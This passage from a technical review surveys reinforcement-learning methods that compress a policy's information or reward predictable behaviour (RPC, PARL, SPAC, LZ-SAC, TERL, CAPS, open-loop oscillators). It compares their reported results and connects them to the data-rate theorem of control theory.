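Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with three other bottlenecks at equal bit rates on four simulated tasks with numerical observations, running each method five times for three million steps. Two were the methods of Igl and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues, and the third gave the policy a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. RPC had the highest return on almost all tasks, and its lead was largest at low bit rates. Eysenbach and colleagues also used two tasks with camera images, where they compared RPC with only the two memoryless methods.

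On Walker, where a two-legged body has to move forward, the limit was 0.3 bits per observation, roughly one yes-or-no answer for every three observations. RPC reached a return of 3,562, the recurrent bottleneck 1,978, and the two plain bottlenecks about 530 each. The prior matters so much here because a walking policy constantly needs information about which leg is in front. With a fixed prior, that information counts toward the limit at every step, although it can nearly always be predicted from the previous step. Including the information penalty in the reward did not help by itself, since Lu and colleagues' method does that and did no better than Igl and colleagues'.

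The recurrent network could in theory have learned the same strategy as RPC. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that recurrent networks are harder to train, so the 44 per cent gap may be partly due to that difficulty.

Even at a rate of 0.3 bits, the encoder processes every observation in full. The rate counts only the information in the encoder's output that the model did not predict. Comparing RPC with a plain bottleneck at equal rates is therefore a fair test of compression, but an RPC policy at 0.3 bits may act on a much richer representation than a plain bottleneck at the same rate.

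On another task, a running "cheetah", Eysenbach and colleagues examined the representation, a list of 50 numbers. Without compression, the policy used all 50. At 10 bits per observation it used ten, and at 0.3 bits it used two. They also estimated how much return each observation was worth, and found that the policy took more bits from the more valuable observations.

A policy that takes in few new bits of information per step does not necessarily walk with a repetitive gait. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) compared RPC on a walking task with a method that rewards regular movement. RPC's movements showed fewer cyclical patterns than that method's, though they were less erratic than SAC's.

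### Driving with few bits

A policy can stay within an information budget by passing on less of what it observes, or by moving to situations where there is less to pass on. It can do the second because, unlike a program that labels photographs, it influences its own future observations. A method that penalizes information only in the training loss, as Igl and colleagues' does, gives the policy little incentive to seek such situations. RPC puts the penalty in the reward, so starting a manoeuvre that will require a lot of information later lowers the policy's expected return.

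Eysenbach and colleagues showed this in a simple driving simulator. In the first task, the car earns reward for going fast on a two-way road and can overtake by moving into the oncoming lane. The trained cars crashed often at first, so the researchers added a penalty of 50 for each crash. The lower the bit rate, the fewer cars the policy passed. Overtaking requires precise, current information about the positions of several cars, and when bits are scarce, the gain in speed is too small to justify using them this way.

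In the second task, the car had to stay in its lane, and the reward for driving a distance $x$ was $(x/2000)^{10}$. This strongly encourages driving fast, because going 10 per cent further multiplies the reward by 2.6. A policy with a budget of 0.1 bits per observation still kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front. The number of bits per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres. If the car in front brakes lightly, that hardly changes what the policy should do next at 30 metres, but at close range the policy has to respond to every change of speed.

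The policy appears cautious because keeping a long gap takes fewer bits. Apart from the reward, the training has no term for caution, so the same pressure would discourage careful behaviour that requires constant observation. A tight limit can still allow reactions to rare dangers, provided that they occur in training and the reward makes them matter. If a pedestrian steps out once in ten thousand observations and the surprise takes 7.3 bits, it adds less than a thousandth of a bit to the average. The limit mostly discourages behaviour like tailgating, which constantly requires new information.

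Eysenbach and colleagues argue that such driving is also easier for others to model. They measured bits, overtakings and distances, but did not test this claim by asking anyone to forecast where the cars would go. They also tested compressed policies with disturbed and missing observations, and proved a bound on the return lost when the policy runs on the model's forecasts alone. The drawbacks they list include a lower reward on the training task and a conflict with exploration, since the states a policy could learn most from may be the hardest to compress. They suggest collecting as much information as possible while exploring and limiting it only when improving the policy.

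### Which distinctions to keep

A budget sets how many bits a policy may use, but not which ones. Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which is older than the information bottleneck, deals with this problem. It gives the fewest bits a message needs if the receiver will accept a certain average error, called the distortion. *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2018) presents an early version of their work that needed a mathematical model of the robot. A footnote explains that the problem is technically a rate-distortion problem, with how badly the robot acts as the distortion. The same is true of other methods that trade bits against reward.

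A summary of a policy's input should preserve what the policy needs to choose good actions, even if it doesn't closely resemble the input. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) therefore measures distortion as regret, the value lost by choosing an action from the summary instead of from the full information. A summary only has to separate cases that need different actions to avoid any regret. If a car 20 centimetres left of centre and one 25 centimetres left need the same correction, the summary can treat them as one case. Cars one centimetre left and one centimetre right need opposite corrections, but choosing the wrong one loses almost no value, so a summary that is allowed a little regret can merge those cases too.

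The rule is harder to apply when a controller needs memory, because two situations that need the same action now may need different ones later. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) studies a controller that cannot fully observe the state, so it holds a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible states. Its memory has $B$ bits, so it has to round its current belief to one of at most $2^B$ typical beliefs, or eight if $B$ is 3. An algorithm picks the list of typical beliefs from simulated runs. It penalises lists that merge beliefs needing different actions, and requires the list to stay usable as new observations repeatedly update the belief. The memory limit applies at every step, whereas RPC's budget is an average that a policy can exceed in one step and make up for in others.

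Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, sets separate limits for states and actions. In walking, "advance the free leg" is one action in function, but it means a command to the right leg when the left is on the ground and to the left leg otherwise. A summary of states alone cannot exploit this, and a summary that also regroups the actions can. Rosas does not fix the level of detail in advance either. He proves that the error in the estimated return is at most

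$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big),$$

where the first term measures how far the simplified problem is from being solved and the second how much the simplification distorts the real one. Training starts with a coarse summary and moves to a finer one once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, since more practice at the coarse level would then bring little. In tests on tasks small enough for a table to list every state, policies came close to the best possible return after discarding much of the information about both states and actions.

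## Rewarding regular movement and action

Limiting the information a policy takes in changes its movements only indirectly. Other methods add a term for the behaviour itself to the training objective. Most run a forecaster alongside the policy and give the policy extra reward for states or actions that the forecaster predicts well. They differ in what the forecaster predicts and the information it uses.

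| Method | What it makes regular | Basis of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability-Aware RL (PARL) | The next state | The present state and action |
| Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC) | The next action | The latest actions |
| Lempel-Ziv Soft Actor-Critic (LZ-SAC) | The next action | Exact repeats among the latest actions |
| Trajectory Entropy RL (TERL) | The action just taken | The states before and after it, and the previous action |
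| Action smoothing (CAPS) | The change from one action to the next | No forecaster |
| Fixed oscillators | The whole series of commands | The clock |

### Penalising an unpredictable path

PARL, the method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, trains a policy to maximise

$$J(\pi)-k\,h(\pi),$$

where $J$ is the discounted return, $h$ is the entropy rate of the states, and $k$ sets the price of unpredictability. With $k=0$ this is ordinary training. With a very high $k$ the return hardly counts, and the best policy for a car on an empty road may be to stay parked.

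Reinforcement learning works with a reward or penalty for each step, so the entropy rate has to be divided among the steps. For each state $s$, the local entropy is

$$\ell_\pi(s)=-\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'\mid s)\log P_\pi(s'\mid s),$$

where $P_\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the probability that $s'$ comes next when the policy is in control. The entropy rate is the average of $\ell_\pi$ over the states the system visits. The difficulty is that $\ell_\pi(s)$ depends on the probabilities of all the actions the policy might take in $s$, so it changes whenever the policy does. PARL therefore replaces it with a surrogate that depends only on the state and the chosen action:

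$$u(s,a)=-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The surrogate measures the uncertainty that remains about the next state once an observer knows the action. It includes uncertainty from wind, tyre grip and other drivers, but not from the policy's own randomness. Suppose a car picks one of two lanes by coin toss every second and always reaches the lane it picked. Its local entropy is one bit, but its surrogate entropy is zero.

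A penalty that ignores coin tosses looks like a poor way to discourage them. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that it still leads to the right minimum. Mixing several actions can only add uncertainty about the next state, so the average surrogate $h_u$ never exceeds the true entropy rate $h$, and for a deterministic policy the two are equal. They also show that some deterministic policy $\hat\pi$ has the lowest surrogate of all. For any other policy $\pi$, then,

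$$h(\hat\pi)=h_u(\hat\pi)\le h_u(\pi)\le h(\pi),$$

and $\hat\pi$ also has the lowest true entropy rate.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and a system that can get from any state to any other under every policy. It also covers only the entropy rate. For the entropy rate combined with the return, Jarne Ornia and colleagues show only that training converges to a local maximum of $J-k\,h_u$, provided that the learned model is accurate and the critics are linear. If training ends at a policy that still chooses actions randomly, the theorem doesn't apply to that policy, and the surrogate doesn't push it to become deterministic.

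The probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ are unknown, so PARL estimates the surrogate from a model that learns during training. A neural network $f(s,a)$ predicts the next state, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the real next states scatter around this prediction in a normal distribution. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with the logarithm of its variance, so the surrogate becomes the logarithm of the network's average squared error. Each round of training has four parts:

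1. Run the policy and store the trajectory.
2. Train the model on the stored transitions.
3. Estimate the entropy rate from the model's errors, and update a second critic that predicts how much entropy will follow from each state.
4. Move the policy in the direction that raises the return minus $k$ times the entropy.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues built one version on PPO and another on SAC. The SAC version keeps the bonus for random actions, and the surrogate does not counteract it.

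When the model predicts a transition almost perfectly, the logarithm falls toward minus infinity and destabilizes training. The experiments therefore use the squared error as the penalty, on the grounds that the logarithm rises whenever the error does. This holds for a single step but not for averages. A policy with squared errors of 0.01 and 1 has a higher average error than one with 0.3 and 0.3, but a lower average logarithm ($-2.3$ against $-1.2$). The squared-error penalty thus weighs large surprises more heavily than the entropy rate does, which may be an improvement for an observer who mainly wants to avoid them.

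### What the entropy figures measure

Two small tasks on a grid show PARL working as intended. In the first, a robot has to reach a goal past a moving obstacle, which it can switch off for a penalty of 0.05 points out of 1. PARL policies consistently switched it off and then crossed freely. In the second, part of the floor is slippery, and a robot on it spins in a random direction with probability 0.35. Policies trained with PPO crossed the slippery part, while PARL policies took the dry path around it, along nearly the same route every time.

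In both tasks the uncertainty came from the surroundings, and the policy could avoid it or remove it. The state includes everything that moves near the robot, so PARL rewards a policy for making both its own movements and its surroundings predictable. Switching off the obstacle in the first task does no harm, but a robot that shares a corridor with people could lower its entropy rate by blocking their way.

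The reported figures have a different meaning for simulated walking bodies. These simulators have deterministic physics, so a deterministic policy leaves almost no true uncertainty about the next state, whatever its gait. Yet Jarne Ornia and colleagues measured an entropy rate of 3.84 on the running cheetah for DDPG, an older algorithm whose policy is deterministic, compared with $-0.02$ for PARL's SAC version. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, so only the differences matter. The gap must come mainly from the learned model, which predicted DDPG's movements much less accurately.

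In the grid worlds, PARL reduces the part of an observer's surprise that comes from chance. In the deterministic simulators, where the observer is a neural network that sees the full state and the action, it mostly reduces the part that comes from the observer's ignorance. This second reduction may well be useful, since people also have to learn how a machine moves, but the theorem about entropy rates doesn't explain it.

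With the PPO version, whether a lower entropy rate reduced the return depended on the task. Across ten trained policies per setting, $k=0.05$ lowered the entropy rate of all three simulated bodies and changed their returns little. At $k=0.25$ the cheetah's return was still no worse than without the penalty, 5,687 against 5,192, while its entropy rate fell from 0.82 to $-0.37$. If the logarithms are natural, the typical squared error of the model's forecasts fell by about 70 per cent. But the same $k$ cut the return of the two-legged walker from 3,145 to 1,794 and that of the four-legged Ant from 3,014 to 1,612. At $k=0.5$ Ant's return was only 1,218, although the runs lasted longer, 986 steps on average instead of 808. The standard version of this task gives one point for every step in which the body has not fallen over, so the lowest-entropy policies seem to have done little besides stay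 upright.

### The motorway and the roundabout

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested PARL in a driving simulator that rewards a car for keeping to a desired speed and penalises collisions. On the motorway, the penalty for unpredictability made the cars slow down and stop overtaking, but on the roundabout the policy with the lowest entropy rate drove faster.

| Road and method | Return | Steps per run | Speed | Entropy rate |
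|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, PPO | 18.88 | 24.4 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Motorway, PARL with $k=1$ | 20.89 | 29.6 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout, PPO | 29.26 | 32.9 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout, PARL with the lowest entropy rate | 17.99 | 23.5 | 3.75 | −2.13 |

The PARL car earned a higher return on the motorway because its runs lasted longer. It earned less per step, 0.71 points against 0.77, because it drove more slowly. Its return also varied less, with the spread around the average falling from 6.74 to 2.05. Here the car's path and outcome were both predictable and its driving was apparently safe, as was also true of the low-information cars that Eysenbach and colleagues trained.

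On the roundabout, the low-entropy policy kept an almost constant speed, a third higher than PPO's, and the model's typical squared error in forecasting the next position was about 85 per cent smaller. But the runs were shorter and the return fell by more than a third. The outcome also became harder to predict, as the spread of the return rose from 10.68 to 13.34 and that of the run length from 11.7 to 17.6 steps.

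Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the policy crosses the roundabout as fast as it can because the roundabout is the main source of complexity in this task. The short runs probably ended in crashes, since a run in this simulator normally continues until time runs out or the car crashes. However, they report no collision counts, so the table doesn't show whether this is right. With a mild penalty of $k=0.1$, the car drove much as it did under PPO, with a return of 28.86 and an entropy rate of $-0.28$.

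A flaw in the objective may contribute to this result. The theory deals with a system that runs forever, but a car that crashes stops producing states. The entropy rate is an average per step, so ending a run early doesn't raise it, and any unpredictability that would follow the crash isn't counted. Only the reward discourages crashing, and a large $k$ reduces the reward's relative weight. Constant speed is easy to predict because it doesn't depend on what the other cars do, and it is dangerous on a roundabout for the same reason.

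### Actions that compress well

PARL's forecaster is given the current state, but an onlooker who sees only the actions has to predict from past ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) train policies whose actions can be predicted this way. They start from the idea that many control problems have repetitive solutions, such as walking, which repeats the same few movements.

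Their first method, SPAC, trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each action from the latest ones. If $\phi$ is the transformer's forecast, the reward becomes

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\phi(a_t\mid a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1})\big].$$

SPAC's penalty is the same as MIRACLE's, except that it uses a forecast from the last $\tau$ actions instead of the policy's overall action frequencies. Suppose a walker strictly alternates between pushing off with its left and right legs. Each leg makes half of the pushes, so MIRACLE's penalty is one bit per push, while SPAC's is almost zero once the transformer has learned the alternation.

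Saanum and colleagues point out that the policy can raise this reward in two ways. It can steer toward states in which its next actions will be regular, or it can act now in a way that makes later actions easier to foresee. In the second case, an action may serve as a signal. A driver who moves to the edge of the lane before every turn is more predictable than one who doesn't, even though the movement is unnecessary.

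The transformer and the policy keep adapting to each other, so the reward changes throughout training. The second method, LZ-SAC, avoids this by using an ordinary file-compression program, LZ4, as the forecaster. LZ4 shortens a file by replacing repeated stretches with references to an earlier copy. For example, it can store the sequence LRLRLRLR as "LR, then go back two symbols and copy six". LZ-SAC rounds the actions down to hundredths, compresses the recent sequence with and without the newest action, and penalizes the policy for the length that action adds, which is little or nothing if the action continues a repeating pattern.

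LZ4 is a narrow measure of regularity because it matches only exact repeats. If a joint command is 0.50 in one cycle and 0.51 in the next, LZ4 finds no match there, although a person would call the movement periodic. Constant commands and commands that jump between two fixed extremes compress best.

Saanum and colleagues compared these methods with SAC and MIRACLE on eight simulated tasks, training five policies per method for a million steps. LZ-SAC learned faster than both on most tasks and often ended with a higher return; at worst, it matched SAC's learning curve. Weakening SAC's bonus for random actions did not eliminate LZ-SAC's lead, so that lead did not come simply from acting less randomly. SPAC did best on two tasks, swinging up a two-link pendulum and steering a fish, but reached only about 75 per cent of LZ-SAC's return on the hopping, running and walking tasks.

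SPAC learned the simpler policies. They sent some joints a constant command for the whole run and switched others between two extremes. One walker pushed itself along mostly with its left leg. Saanum and colleagues divided each policy's return by the entropy of its actions. SPAC had the highest return per bit on five tasks, and LZ-SAC had the highest on the other three.

Some of the regularity came from holding actions fixed, independently of either penalty. In all these experiments, each chosen action was held for two to eight simulator steps, a common practice that speeds up training. For the walking and hopping bodies, Saanum and colleagues picked the number of steps that gave the best results. On the running walker this was four for SPAC and two for the others, so SPAC's policy made half as many decisions per second.

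They also tested directly whether the forecasters had learned to predict useful behaviour. The trained policy chose the first 15 actions of a run, and the forecaster then generated each later action from the previous ones, without any observations. The transformer generally did best. LZ4, a general-purpose compression algorithm with no built-in information about walking, came close to it on the running cheetah and walker. On the fish task, random actions beat the transformer when it started from 15 actions, but not when it started from 25.

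### Inferring an action from its effect

A forecaster that sees only past actions makes large errors when the right action depends on the surroundings. For this reason Bang You, Chenxu Wang and Huaping Liu give theirs access to the states in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*. Their method, TERL, first turns each state into a representation $z_t$ and then maximises

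$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\alpha\,H(a_1,\dots,a_{T-1}\mid z_1,\dots,z_T).$$

The second term is the uncertainty about the whole series of actions for someone who has the whole series of representations. Since nobody can compute it directly, TERL trains a network $q$ to predict the actions. A wrong forecast adds surprise and never removes any, so the network's average surprise is an upper bound on the entropy. Each step then earns a modified reward:

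$$r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\log q(a_t\mid z_t,z_{t+1},a_{t-1}).$$

The network receives $z_{t+1}$, the representation of the state that follows the action, so it infers the action after the fact rather than forecasting it. This is like looking at two photographs of a car, taken a tenth of a second apart, and working out which way the driver turned the wheel. Predicting the turn beforehand is harder, and a policy can score well on the inference task while remaining hard to anticipate.

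TERL had the highest average score on all six tasks in the comparison by You, Wang and Liu, who trained each method 20 times per task. The RPC column gives results from their own implementation, which shares its code base with the other methods.

| Task | TERL | SAC | RPC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 humanoid, walking | 137 | 85 | 26 | 5 |
| Hopper, standing | 920 | 683 | 568 | 593 |
| Walker, walking | 972 | 962 | 940 | 939 |
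| Cheetah, running | 842 | 811 | 772 | 787 |
| Humanoid, walking | 479 | 317 | 53 | 1 |
| Quadruped, walking | 918 | 738 | 842 | 595 |

TERL scores much higher than SAC on four tasks. Its lead on the cheetah task is within the margin of error, and both methods score near the maximum of 1,000 on the walker task.

LZ-SAC scored below SAC on all six tasks here, although it matched or beat SAC in Saanum and colleagues' experiments. The margins of error overlap on four of the six tasks, but on the two humanoids LZ-SAC hardly learned to walk. Three tasks appear in both papers (the standing hopper, the running cheetah and the walking quadruped), so the choice of tasks can't fully explain the difference. The training settings also differed. Saanum and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher and tuned the penalty for each agent, while You, Wang and Liu kept SAC's default settings unless they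 stated otherwise and tuned the weight $\alpha$ of their own method on the test tasks. In both papers the new method did best overall. Twenty runs per task give a better measure of chance variation than five, but they don't correct for settings that suit one method more than another.

### Where the regular gaits come from

You, Wang and Liu found that TERL's walker moved in a repeating cycle of four phases. They also saved trajectories from five tasks, rounded the numbers to one decimal place and compressed the files with bzip2. TERL's compressed files were the smallest on average.

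The entropy in TERL's objective does not explain this. If the policy is deterministic, the representations determine every action, so no uncertainty about the actions remains once the representations are known, whether the policy produces a steady walk or a wild stagger. The objective therefore does not favour periodic policies over other deterministic ones. Among random policies, it favours those with less randomness, which partly cancels the bonus for random actions that TERL inherits from SAC.

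The regularity could come from the gap between the true entropy and the bound. The network $q$ has limited capacity and training time, so it predicts simple and frequently repeated actions better than complicated ones. It also takes the previous action as input, which helps most when commands change in a regular way. A policy that maximises the modified reward would then favour actions that are easy for this network to learn. This is a reasonable meaning of "simple", but it depends on the network, and a larger or better-trained one would weaken the preference.

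The small size of the bonus also makes this explanation doubtful. You, Wang and Liu set $\alpha$ to 0.00001 on five tasks and to 0.0001 on the walker. If the network predicts all 21 joint commands of the humanoid correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each, the bonus is about 0.0003 points per step, on a task where a step can earn up to one point. They also trained the walker with larger values of $\alpha$. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 shrank the compressed files by 2 per cent, and only $\alpha=0.01$ halved them. They give no scores for that last setting, so the effect of the more regular gait on the score is unknown.

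The smaller files may come mainly from better walking. Saanum and colleagues found that a walker's actions become more compressible as it learns, because a good gait is repetitive. Any method that helps a policy learn to walk would then also produce smaller files. You, Wang and Liu treat SAC as TERL with $\alpha=0$, but TERL also adds an encoder and updates the policy differently, and either change could help learning. Running TERL with only its bonus switched off would show how much the bonus contributes.

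### Smoothing the commands

A designer can discourage erratic commands without any forecaster by penalising the difference between neighbouring actions. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. It maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda_T\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\,\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert.$$

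The first penalty keeps each action close to the next one. The second keeps the action similar when the state differs slightly. Here $\bar s_t$ is the state plus random noise about as large as the expected measurement error. Both penalties apply directly to the policy network during its updates and leave the reward unchanged.

Mysore and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a point must follow a moving target in one dimension. The ideal action equals the remaining distance. Standard algorithms instead learned something close to a switch between full power in one direction and full power in the other, and the point oscillated around the target. With CAPS, the learned rule was much closer to the ideal linear one.

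When a policy is smooth, its next command will be about the same as its current one. If a command changes by at most 0.02 per step, predicting that it will stay the same gives an error of at most 0.02 after one step, but the error can reach 0.2 after ten. Over a longer period, a smooth policy can drift anywhere, so its entropy rate may be high.

Mysore and colleagues measured smoothness by averaging the frequencies in the command signal, weighted by their strength, so rapid jitter gives a high number. They combined CAPS with four standard algorithms on four simulated tasks, training 11 policies for each combination, and the commands became smoother on average in every combination. The effect on reward depended on the task. On the pendulum, SAC's average reward fell from $-140$ to $-166$ because the smoother policy took longer to reach the upright position. On Ant, all four algorithms scored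 higher with CAPS, though the results varied widely between runs.

They then flew a real quadrotor drone with policies trained in simulation. Each policy had to turn the drone at the rates the pilot requested. They compared these policies with the best one from Neuroflight, an earlier system that relied on an elaborate reward for smooth control.

| Controller | Error in turning rate (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Roughness of commands |
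|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned controller | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| CAPS, first penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| CAPS, second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79 per cent, and all ten policies trained with it could fly safely, whereas only a handful of Neuroflight's could. It also allowed a much simpler reward. However, the drone followed the pilot less closely, with nearly twice Neuroflight's error, which Mysore and colleagues consider acceptable for real flight. The CAPS drone is more predictable to someone listening to its motors, but it responds less exactly when a pilot requests a certain turn. The car in gusty wind had the same trade-off between steady steering and a steady position.

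A follow-up, *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the first penalty as the greater influence on smoothness, but the drone flights suggest the opposite. The second penalty alone gave commands a third as rough as the first alone did, although the drone followed the pilot far less accurately.

Engineers commonly filter the output of conventional controllers, but doing this to a learned policy, instead of changing the policy itself, can make control worse. A policy trained without a filter has not learned to compensate for delayed or weakened commands, so it overcorrects. When Mysore and colleagues tried filtering on the target-following task, two of the filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third led to a complete loss of control.

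### Walking by the clock

The most regular commands are those that don't depend on observations at all. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, make simulated bodies walk by moving each joint back and forth on a fixed schedule. The desired position of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t)=a_i\sin\big(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i\big)+b_i.$$

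The amplitude $a_i$ sets how far the joint swings, the offset $b_i$ sets the middle of the swing, and the phase shift $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two speeds. A search program tries many settings of these numbers and keeps those with a high total reward. Once the search has finished, anyone can compute every command in advance.

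Raffin and colleagues ran each method ten times on five standard tasks. The first two score columns below show each method's scores after a million steps of practice, and the last shows the oscillators' scores after three million.

| Task | SAC | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
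| Swimmer | 240 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The oscillators scored far lower than SAC on every task except swimming, but overall they did about as well as PPO with roughly 1/800 as many parameters. Raffin and colleagues had not expected them to work on the hopper and the walker, which have to keep their balance. The comparison favours the oscillators in one respect. Their commands are fixed in advance, but a conventional controller turns each desired position into a force by comparing it with the joint's actual position, so the forces still respond to what the body does.

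Raffin and colleagues also tried both methods on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, after training in a simulator that left out the behaviour of the motors. In simulation, SAC's policy was faster, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55 for the oscillators. On the real robot, SAC's policy moved the robot at just 0.04 metres per second because its rapid, jerky commands did not translate into walking. Those commands could also have damaged the motors. The oscillators reached 0.36 metres per second, the fastest walk recorded for that robot. Training SAC with random variations in the simulated physics, or with a reward for smoothness, might have narrowed the gap, but they left both out to compare the methods without such help.

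A schedule of commands is perfectly predictable, but the movement it produces is predictable only while the ground and the body behave as expected. After a hard push, the oscillators continue the same leg movements even if the robot is lying on its side. Raffin and colleagues therefore suggest combining a fixed rhythm with a learned policy that corrects it when the robot stumbles or has to turn. They don't offer the oscillators as a replacement for learned policies.

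## How little information control can do with

Raffin and colleagues' oscillators make simulated bodies walk without any observations, but no fixed schedule of movements can balance a broomstick on a palm. Balancing requires observing the stick and correcting for its movement. Control theorists have worked out the minimum amount of observation that such a task requires, and this minimum limits how far anyone can compress a policy.

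They picture a sensor that sends the controller $R$ bits per step over a link. The system is linear, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix $A$ are the factors by which deviations grow or shrink in one step if nobody acts, each along its own direction. A direction is unstable if its factor is larger than 1 in size. The data-rate theorem gives the rate needed to keep the state within bounds:

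$$R>\sum_{|\lambda_i|\ge 1}\log_2|\lambda_i|.$$

Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, credit the earliest versions of the theorem to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul. Other researchers later extended it to more general and noisy systems.

### A deviation that quadruples

If a position $x$ on a line obeys $x_{t+1}=4x_t+u_t$, the theorem requires more than $\log_2 4=2$ bits per step. Suppose the controller can locate $x$ only to within an interval one metre long. One step later the interval is four metres long. The action $u_t$ doesn't shorten it, because it shifts every possible position by the same amount. Only information can shorten the interval, and each bit narrows $x$ to one half of it.

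With two bits per step, the controller narrows an uncertainty of one metre to 25 centimetres, which grows back to one metre by the next step, so the uncertainty stays constant. With three bits, it halves at every step and is down to a millimetre after ten. With one bit, it doubles at every step and exceeds a kilometre after ten.

Encoding the messages more efficiently doesn't help. In $n$ steps at two bits each, the controller can receive at most $4^n$ different messages, so it can choose among at most $4^n$ sequences of actions. The original metre stretches to $4^n$ metres in that time, and one sequence of actions can bring only one metre of that into a target range one metre long. Bringing all of it into a smaller target would take more sequences than the controller has.

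Noise adds uncertainty at every step, so the state never settles exactly. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that a sensor that sends one of a fixed number of possible messages at each step needs five possible messages here, or 2.32 bits. If the noise never exceeds $B$ in size, five messages keep $x$ within $5B$ of zero and eight keep it within $2B$. If the noise can be arbitrarily large, the controller also needs a way to find the state again after a rare big shock.

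A constant delay lets deviations grow larger before the controller can react, but it does not raise the minimum number of distinct messages needed. Lost messages do raise it. Under Kostina and colleagues' formula, five distinct messages are enough only if at least 86 per cent of transmissions arrive, with the losses spread evenly. With eight, the link can lose almost a third of transmissions.

A controller also needs more bits when its model of the system is inaccurate. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2018) studies a controller that knows each growth factor only within a range. If the factor lies between 3.6 and 4.4, the paper's formula requires six messages, although five would be enough if the factor were known to be exactly 4.4. An error in the factor matters more the farther $x$ is from zero, so the sensor has to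 divide the outer parts of $x$'s range more finely.

The same calculation applies to an observer tracking a chaotic machine. The humanoid that Young and Pugeault trained with SAC had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.19. If that is per step, an observer needs at least $0.19/\ln 2=0.27$ new bits at every step to keep the forecast from becoming less accurate. After they trained the humanoid further for stability, that minimum fell to 0.005 bits.

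### Tasks that need almost no watching

If the factor is 0.5 instead of 4, every deviation halves on its own. Kostina and colleagues' controller does nothing in such cases. Walking on flat ground can be similar. If the effect of a small stumble shrinks from one stride to the next, a robot can follow the clock. After a hard push, the robot may be outside the range in which deviations shrink, and following the clock is then not enough.

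A task can need feedback even when its commands are simple. A perfectly balanced broomstick needs only the simplest command, to hold still, but without feedback the slightest error grows until the stick falls. A periodic movement also needs feedback if its errors grow from cycle to cycle.

For nonlinear systems, Kawan and Yüksel report that the theorem's formula still holds for settling at a point of rest, with the growth factors measured close to that point. Approximations made there hardly work far from it. A walking body has no single growth factor, because its motion changes whenever a foot lands. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a walking policy needed many more bits each time the body touched the ground. Compressed policies took longer steps and so landed less often.

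Their two-legged walker still managed with only 0.3 bits per observation. The standard version of that simulator gives 125 observations a second, so the policy used about 37 bits per second. For a rough comparison, the tilt of an upright pendulum one metre tall grows about 23-fold in a second. By the data-rate theorem, balancing it takes at least 4.5 bits per second, or 0.036 per observation, about an eighth of what the walker used. A real walker has more unstable directions than the pendulum, and each one adds to the minimum.

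The 0.3 bits also leave out everything the policy had already predicted. The theory of control over links counts information in a similar way, with a quantity called directed information:

$$I(X\to U)=\sum_{t} I(X_1,\dots,X_t;\,U_t\mid U_1,\dots,U_{t-1}).$$

Each term of the directed information is what the current action reveals about the states so far, beyond what earlier actions revealed. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) uses this measure because it follows the causal path from observation to action. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) shows that in a linear system the sensor can come close to the minimum by sending only the innovation, which is the difference between the state the controller expected and the true one. RPC cannot get below the theoretical minimum by leaving out predicted bits, because its bit rate can never be lower than the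 directed information.

Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, extended this to nonlinear systems. Let $F$ be the lowest directed information per step with which any controller can keep the average cost below a chosen level. They proved that the lowest rate $R$ for a real link satisfies

$$F\le R\le F+\log_2(F+3.4)+2+\tfrac1n,$$

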